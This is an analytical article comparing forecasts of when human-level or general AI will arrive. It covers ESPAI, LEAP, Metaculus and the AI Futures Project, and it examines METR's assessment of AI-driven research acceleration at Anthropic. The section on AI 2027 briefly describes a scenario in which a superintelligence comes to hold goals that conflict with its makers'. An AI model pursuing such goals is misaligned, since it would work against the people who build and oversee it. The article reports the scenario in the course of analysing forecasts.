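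The 2016 date changed from 2061 to 2058 because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently. They drew one gamma curve from the median shape and median scale of everyone's curves, instead of averaging the curves. They preferred this method partly because outliers affect it less. It barely changed the 50% date but narrowed the range. The 10% date for the 2016 answers moved seven years later, to 2032. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI will never arrive.

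The form of the question again made a large difference, with people who named years giving earlier dates than people who named probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the first group's forecasts as 57% shorter, but they seem to have read this straight from a coefficient of −0.57 in a regression on a logarithmic scale. That coefficient means the wait was about 43% shorter (1 − e^−0.57). They ask anyone who cites the regression results to add that none would remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they made.

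Although the HLMI date had hardly moved since 2016, researchers' forecasts for 13 of 18 narrower milestones had become earlier. The 50% date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These forecasts became earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, asking when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public rather than when it would be feasible.

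The pattern reversed between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds, when Grace and colleagues found a large shift for HLMI but hardly any for individual tasks. Many researchers do not seem to treat progress on particular tasks as a reason to expect HLMI sooner. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a researcher's date for HLMI and the same researcher's dates for the milestones. However, each milestone had only about 37 forecasts on average, and tests of the overall shift since 2016 gave mixed results.

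### Asking the same people again

When a survey draws a new sample each time, it is hard to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have replied. Zhang and colleagues therefore also recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. To the team's knowledge, nobody had previously recontacted respondents for a forecast of AI progress.

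These 49 people answered the same question as before, in the same form and with the strict 2016 definition. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, their 10% date from 2037 to 2042, and their 90% date from 2105 to 2134.

In just over three years, the 50% date moved 14 years further into the future, so the forecast horizon grew from about 46 years to 57.

The shift was not statistically significant in the team's tests (p-values of 0.10 and 0.11). If the group's views had not changed, differences at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten. With only 49 people, though, the tests could easily have missed a real change.

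The two forms of the question also gave different results, which the appendix to *Forecasting AI Progress* reports separately:

| What respondents gave | People | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 | p-value for all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 27 | 47 (2063) | 40 (2059) | 0.86 |
| Probability of HLMI within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% | 0.03 |

Among the people who named years, the median 50% date moved about four years earlier. The later combined date therefore comes mainly from the 22 people who named probabilities, and a p-value of 0.03 in one of two small groups is weak evidence.

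The year 2076 also depends heavily on the fitted curves. In 2019 at least half of those 22 people put the chance of HLMI within 40 years, or by about 2059, at 10% or less. The questionnaire did not ask them about any later year. Their 50% dates are extrapolations from answers well below 50%, and a different type of curve could have moved them by decades.

The 49 people may not represent the original 352 either. Among everyone who replied to the second survey, 14% had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. Researchers educated in Asia had given much earlier dates in 2016, which may be why the recontacted group's initial forecast was 2062 rather than the full sample's 2058. This can't explain why the group's forecast then moved later, because the same people gave both sets of answers. But the researchers who dropped out could have changed their minds differently.

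The recontacted researchers' answers show no sign that forecasts were getting earlier before 2020, which agrees with the new sample's 2060 and with ESPAI's almost unchanged date in 2022. They gave their second answers about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we don't know whether they later gave earlier dates, as ESPAI respondents did on average. Zhang and colleagues recommended following larger groups for longer, partly to find out whether forecasts tend to change before major advances.

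## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Zhang and colleagues wanted someone to follow a larger group of forecasters for longer. The Forecasting Research Institute has done so since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks the same people new questions about once a month and plans to continue through 2028. On the website Metaculus, anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. In 2026, the LEAP panel and Metaculus forecasters gave dates for the arrival of AGI that were almost two decades apart.

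### Who sits on LEAP

In its launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute set out to map what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The panel started with 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. "Expert" means something different here than in ESPAI, where every respondent had published AI research.

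The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially keen participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the national population, but this can't correct for any effect their keenness has on their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, about four in five of those on the LEAP panel, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. That turnout isn't comparable with ESPAI's latest response rate of 10%, because LEAP's rate is measured only among people who had already agreed to join.

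All three groups answer the same questions and explain their reasoning, and the institute compares their forecasts on each question. In the first three waves, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. There was no statistically significant difference between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts in 69% of comparisons. Where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually predicted less progress.

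The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between expert groups and found 32 significant differences at the 5% level, which it considers similar to chance. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some small differences may be real, but there was no sign of a general split between optimistic industry staff and sceptical economists.

### The AGI dates from Wave 8

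LEAP's AGI forecast comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms top professionals at non-physical work. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

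Multiplying these figures by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| Experts' forecast | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or at about 2057 if the experts' forecasts are spread evenly across those years. This is the figure to compare with unconditional forecasts. The calculation is approximate, partly because the experts who doubt that AGI will ever arrive may also be the ones who give late dates.

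A heading in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* omits the condition, referring to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", although the text below it explains the condition correctly.

LEAP has asked for this date only once, so it can't yet show whether the panel's AGI forecast is changing. The closest it has to a trend comes from asking panelists in both Wave 1 and Wave 8 how much AI will matter by 2040. They answered on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

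Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most of the experts' shift was in the middle of the scale. The chance they gave of AI reaching level 9 or 10 rose only from 32% in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8.

The superforecasters' estimates moved about twice as far as the experts', and by Wave 8 the superforecasters were no longer consistently the more cautious group. Their AGI date was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

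The next two waves did not update the AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. In Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panelists forecast life expectancy, economic growth and other benefits under different speeds of AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results. Those forecasts show what panelists think would follow from rapid progress, but not how likely they think such progress is.

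### Forecasting what other panelists will say

There is no official record of whether AGI exists, as there is for an election result, so the institute asks panelists to predict the panel's own later judgement. Researchers call this intersubjective resolution. It gives a vague question a definite answer, which lets the institute score forecasts and reward accurate ones.

The drawback is that the forecast now depends on how the panel will describe AI as well as on what AI will be like. A panelist who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 may still expect colleagues to argue about it until 2050. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so someone would have to extend or revive the panel to settle a forecast about 2050.

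A question from Wave 1 caused a public dispute over this method. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality.

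The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 when it published the results in November 2025.

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. If a candidate is forecast to win 55% of the vote, her chance of winning isn't necessarily 55% and might be close to 100%.

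In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that even asking which description the panel would pick *most often* would not simply reveal a forecaster's own view of AI progress. The two would match only if the forecaster was sure that the panel would judge correctly. The question the survey actually asks is even further from the forecaster's own view, because it asks what share of the panel would pick each description.

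Some algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and b the share that would choose it even if it hadn't. The average share the forecaster should expect is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

An answer of 23% is consistent with quite different beliefs about AI:

| If progress is rapid, share choosing "rapid" (a) | If it isn't, share choosing "rapid" (b) | Forecaster's own probability (p) |
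|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Even this assumes that forecasters reported an average. Someone with the beliefs in the first row might just as reasonably have reported the most likely share, which is zero.

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that the method relies on the wisdom of the crowd. He agreed only that the text should say "best matching", since reality might fit none of the three descriptions well. The institute later accepted the objection to probabilities too. On 25 November 2025 it corrected its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in the full report.

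The forum user also objected that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose, and the new wording does not address this. The slow scenario already includes AI that can do half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The author replied that "best matching" covers such views, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If people disagree that much about what AI can do today, they may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

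The AGI question in Wave 8 asks how likely it is that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a probability rather than a share. It is the probability of that agreement, not of AGI itself.

### What the two Metaculus questions require

Each forecaster on Metaculus enters a curve showing how likely the event is by any given date. The site combines each person's latest curve, gives recent ones more weight, and publishes the median and quartiles of the result. A burst of new forecasts can therefore move the published dates even if most participants have not changed their forecasts.

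Two of its questions supply most of the "Metaculus AGI dates" in circulation. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. It asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a single unified system that can do all of these:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
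- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

These are school-level or hobby-level tasks, not jobs. But a single system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the hardest one and on whether anyone runs them all.

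The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's play-money betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that question's criteria. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions across many fields, solve programming problems and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

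Apart from the robot test, this is still a much narrower target than LEAP's. For example, a system could pass all these tests and still do legal work worse than most lawyers.

Metaculus shows forecasters background text that cites a study in which half of AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. That date matches the combined median from Müller and Bostrom's poll, so the old figure may still influence some forecasters' initial estimates.

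### How the Metaculus dates have moved

In early 2020, when only about 20 people had made forecasts, the median date for weakly general AI was 2050. It later fell to October 2042 and then, according to The Decoder, to 2026 within about a year, by which time 747 people had taken part. It has since moved in both directions.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
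| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026, first copy | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Mid-2026 or later, second copy | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved about six months earlier between February and August 2025, then returned to October 2027 within two months. Its date for general AI moved about nine months later over the year to February 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Less than three weeks after that, Longterm Wiki recorded a date seven months earlier. Shifts this large over a few weeks probably reflect who happened to update their forecasts more than any change in AI.

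Metaculus's latest medians are uncertain because two copies of its list of questions give different figures for the same day, 26 July 2026. If the second copy is more recent, forecasters moved the date for general AI about two years earlier within a few months.

A move to a later date does not necessarily mean a loss of confidence, though press reports often treat it that way. The February 2025 forecast for weakly general AI already covered a wide range of dates, with a 25% chance of arrival by 25 December 2025, 50% by October 2027 and 75% by March 2032.

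If a forecaster with exactly that curve had learned only that no such system had appeared by Christmas, he should have moved his 50% date to around the start of 2030. He had originally given a 62.5% chance by then, assuming he spread the later probability evenly. Both mid-2026 dates are well before that, so the forecasters who moved to August 2028 had come to expect such a system sooner than the passing of time alone would justify.

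### A poll of 103 researchers

Respondents to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 gave even earlier dates. Of the 103 respondents, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already existed, and the median respondent expected it in three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031.

If Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the 22.3% who said AGI already existed would run from about 15% to 31%, well above zero. The interval for the 66% who said AGI already existed or would come within five years would be roughly 57% to 75%, a majority even at the low end.

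These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that people with strong views were more likely to answer. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. People with that opinion may have been keener to take part and may also expect AGI sooner.

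The 23 people who said AGI exists looked at the same systems as everyone else and decided that those systems met Cybernews' definition, which is not really a forecast. So the poll is best read as evidence that researchers disagree about whether current systems are AGI. Under a rule like LEAP's, which requires more than half of a panel to agree, AGI would not yet count as having arrived.

### Why the dates are decades apart

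In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 and Metaculus gave 2032 for "general AI". This 18-year difference understates the gap, because Metaculus' curve includes the possibility that AGI never arrives or arrives after 2200, while LEAP's 2050 excludes a fifth of the probability. With LEAP's overall date of about 2057, which includes that fifth, the gap is about 25 years.

Differences in definition probably explain most of the gap between the forecasts. On Metaculus in February 2025, the medians for the weak and general definitions were almost five years apart, even though much the same people answered both questions. LEAP's definition is more demanding still in most respects, since it covers every primarily non-physical occupation and sets the standard at the 90th percentile. LEAP's definition also concerns occupations, and researchers in ESPAI gave dates more than half a century later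 when asked about occupations instead of tasks. LEAP's wording could have a similar effect, but the institute would have to ask some panelists about tasks and others about occupations to find out.

The choice of participants also matters, though less obviously. Within LEAP, people with proven forecasting skill and people with expertise in AI gave AGI dates only three years apart, so neither quality seems to lead to a date around 2030. Self-selection might, because Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to answer questions about it. The same is true of the AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's poll. It isn't clear that self-selection makes forecasters less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI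 progress over the previous 18 months the most.

Incentives probably explain little. Both organisations score forecasts, which encourages care on questions that resolve within months. But a panelist who says 2050 and a Metaculus user who says 2032 will not be scored for decades, if ever. For now they have little to gain except a reputation for good judgement. Manifold, whose users bet play money on the same criteria as Metaculus' harder question, has shown an expected year of 2036. That is an average rather than a median, so a small chance of a very late date can make it later.

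Speed of updating can't explain the gap between LEAP and Metaculus in the spring of 2026, because people gave both sets of answers within a few months of each other. Speed matters more in comparisons of either one with ESPAI, whose 2042 estimate comes from December 2024. It also matters after a surprise. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes how several prominent forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, revised their dates after a new report from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. Thezvi complained that most of the evidence had been public for months and that they should have moved earlier. A Metaculus user could have entered that change the same day, but LEAP's published AGI date will stay at 2050 until the institute asks again.

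## The shortest forecasts: AI Futures and company leaders

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, revised its dates in November 2026 after METR reported on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. That is 15 years before ESPAI's latest date for HLMI, but the milestone is narrower, since machines could do AI research without being able to nurse a patient or wire a house.

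### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. It describes how AI might progress, by the end of 2027, from simple agents to a superintelligence whose goals conflict with those of its makers. The plot forks towards the end, and appendices give the authors' numerical forecasts.

A scenario describes one course of events, so its dates need not match anyone's median forecast. This one ran faster than its authors' medians but was close to the time most of them thought most likely, 2027 or 2028. The median is later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of arrival before 2027, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and a little less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls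 after 2028 because she gives only a 32% chance of arrival by the end of that year.

The same applies to the plot. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the scenario's co-authors, gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would adopt the particular goals they have in the story.

Over the rest of 2025 the authors moved their own dates later, to around 2030 or beyond for the full automation of coding. In April 2026 they moved them earlier again. Part of the difficulty in following these revisions is that the group forecasts several milestones:

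- Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

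In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that it felt somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029.

Less than three months later, the whole group's forecasts were shorter than his had been. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's horizon for SAR fell from about 28 months in August to 14 months at most in November.

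LEAP's experts give roughly a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give about two to three times that probability to a more demanding level of performance by 2027. LEAP's panel answered in the spring, before METR's report, but its forecasts would have had to change a great deal to close the gap.

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that matters more than it would have a year earlier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Lifland and colleagues also want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If the industry did pause and SAR then didn't arrive in 2027, that would not show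 that the forecast was wrong.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The November update relies most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

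METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the finding that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This estimate is based partly on evidence METR could not publish. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, but they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain.

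The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a benchmark can score. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, which makes up much of what a researcher or manager does.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x instead of 1.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

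The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7x in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise did not change.

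The comparison period matters too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the field as a whole was not progressing slowly then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the faster trend from early 2024, about when METR's comparison period starts.

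Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right on more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, and it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as more computing power, more staff or a few good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

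The direct evidence for AI's share is thin. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

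In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Lifland and colleagues combine METR's two estimates to get a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If separate causes multiply the pace of progress, and AI is responsible for a share *s* of an overall acceleration *A* on a logarithmic scale, then AI's contribution is

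A^s = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The remaining causes contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two multiply to 2. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index result and adding it to 1 gives 1.72, so the choice of formula hardly matters. The inputs matter a great deal:

| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 50% | Due to AI, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 1.14x | 1.23x |
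| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.18x | 1.31x |
| 2x (METR's estimate) | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x (METR's high figure) | 1.73x | 2.41x |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. His forecast would be about right under the all-developers estimate but badly wrong under METR's main estimate.

The AI Futures figure of 1.7x covers only the acceleration due to AI, while the 1.7x in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card covers acceleration from all causes.

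A 1.7x acceleration in overall progress is also a much larger change than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive. That productivity gain would speed up progress by less than 1.7x, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and compete for the computing power to run them. Lifland and colleagues stress this difference. It may also explain why employees reported 12x while overall progress sped up by less than two, if most of their extra productivity goes into work that does not limit progress.

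In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration reaches this level about five months later, in the spring of 2027. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, an earlier grading had found that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point.

### From a faster pace to a date

A speed-up in October 2026 does not itself give a date for SAR. Lifland and colleagues therefore extrapolate in several ways:

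| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
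| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improving itself without extra hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated futures that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The simplest method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate until it passes the level needed for SAR. It leaves out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the date earlier. Its two results differ only in whether they account for uncertainty about the model's settings.

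The labour-uplift method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues suggest that assuming an exponential curve may be too cautious, but also that people may exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR has little confidence in the polls, so the exaggeration may well be large.

The uplift-per-point method's result depends on how much of the speed-up is assumed to have happened by a year ago. If the self-reported gains are accurate, some of it had, and SAR arrives in December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, all of it came in the past year, so the trend is steeper and SAR arrives in July.

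In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in capability. That condition is one of the main points of dispute about what would follow human-level AI. A forecaster who gives it a 50% chance should give the resulting date only half weight.

Almost all of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several rely on Anthropic's figures about itself, and the filtered model takes the 1.7x as given. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, those dates are all too early. The automation-level method depends least on METR's estimate. Benjamin Todd's similar extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which thezvi quotes, has Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

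All of the methods also assume that a recent trend will continue, but the last tasks that need a human may be harder to automate than the earlier ones. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion.

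### A result the model had almost ruled out

The AI Futures Model did not predict this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and spend part of the update looking for what went wrong, but they reach no firm conclusion.

A surprise on this scale can mean that the model was wrong or that the new measurement is. Suppose a forecaster trusted the model completely and gave a speed-up of at least 1.7x a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report roughly what it did seven times in ten if the speed-up were real, and one time in ten if it were not. After reading the report she should think the chance is

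(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 0.23

or 23%. If METR would make that mistake only one time in fifty, the answer rises to 59%. To be confident in the 1.7x, she has to think either that METR is very unlikely to have overestimated it, or that the model deserved little trust in the first place. METR's own range, which goes down to 1.3x, makes the first of these hard to defend. Distrusting the model is more reasonable, but it also weakens the forecasts that come from it.

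This problem is most severe for the February 2027 date. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model with its old settings, ran many simulated futures, and discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. Because the model assigned such a speed-up a very low probability, the remaining futures are unusual ones in which AI tends to be good at research already and to improve quickly. Also requiring the speed-up to be only 1.2x in May 2026 moves the dates later, because it rules out many of the fastest futures.

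Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions. Their simplest extrapolation also gives 2027, even without further acceleration, so the case for SAR in 2027 is better than the case for February. But the 2027 case still depends on a rate of progress that METR inferred from about one year of data at one company.

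### Anthropic's figures and the replies

In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Less than two months later METR reported a twofold acceleration from all causes, of which the part due to AI comes to about 1.7x. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A true figure of 1.7x would be consistent with both of Anthropic's statements.

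Anthropic seems to have been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

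According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that on her reading the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

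A measurement with a range of 1.3x to 3x cannot show whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above 2x. That difference matters for a company policy with a threshold at 2x, but much less for a forecast.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published, in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have helped other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

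Outside the company, thezvi was surprised mainly that others were surprised. He had already moved his forecast earlier and changed it only slightly after the report. He argued that anyone who now needed to make a large revision had probably misjudged the earlier evidence. Neither METR's own team nor Todd had expected a substantial acceleration. Todd wrote in the spring that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

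### What company leaders and prominent researchers have said

Many of the dates the public hears come from heads of AI companies and famous researchers, usually in interviews and essays. They seldom give a probability and often don't clearly define what they are predicting. The table gives a notable dated forecast from each person, with an earlier one where the comparison is useful. Some of these statements are several years old, so they show what the person expected then.

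| Person | When | What | Forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks | Possibly as early as 2026, or much later | In 2023, two or three years for AI that could pass in conversation for a well-educated person |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in a few thousand days, or about the early 2030s | In 2023, AI beyond expert level in most fields, conceivably within ten years |
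| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of people | Five to ten years | In 2023, a few years, maybe within a decade |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | In 2024, the end of 2025; in 2022, AGI by 2029 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | 30 to 50 years or longer |
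| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | Human-level AI | A few years to a few decades | Decades or even centuries |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Years, if not a decade | |
| Gary Marcus | 2022 | AGI | Offered to bet that it would not exist by the end of 2029 | |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable knowledge work as well as people | About a decade | |

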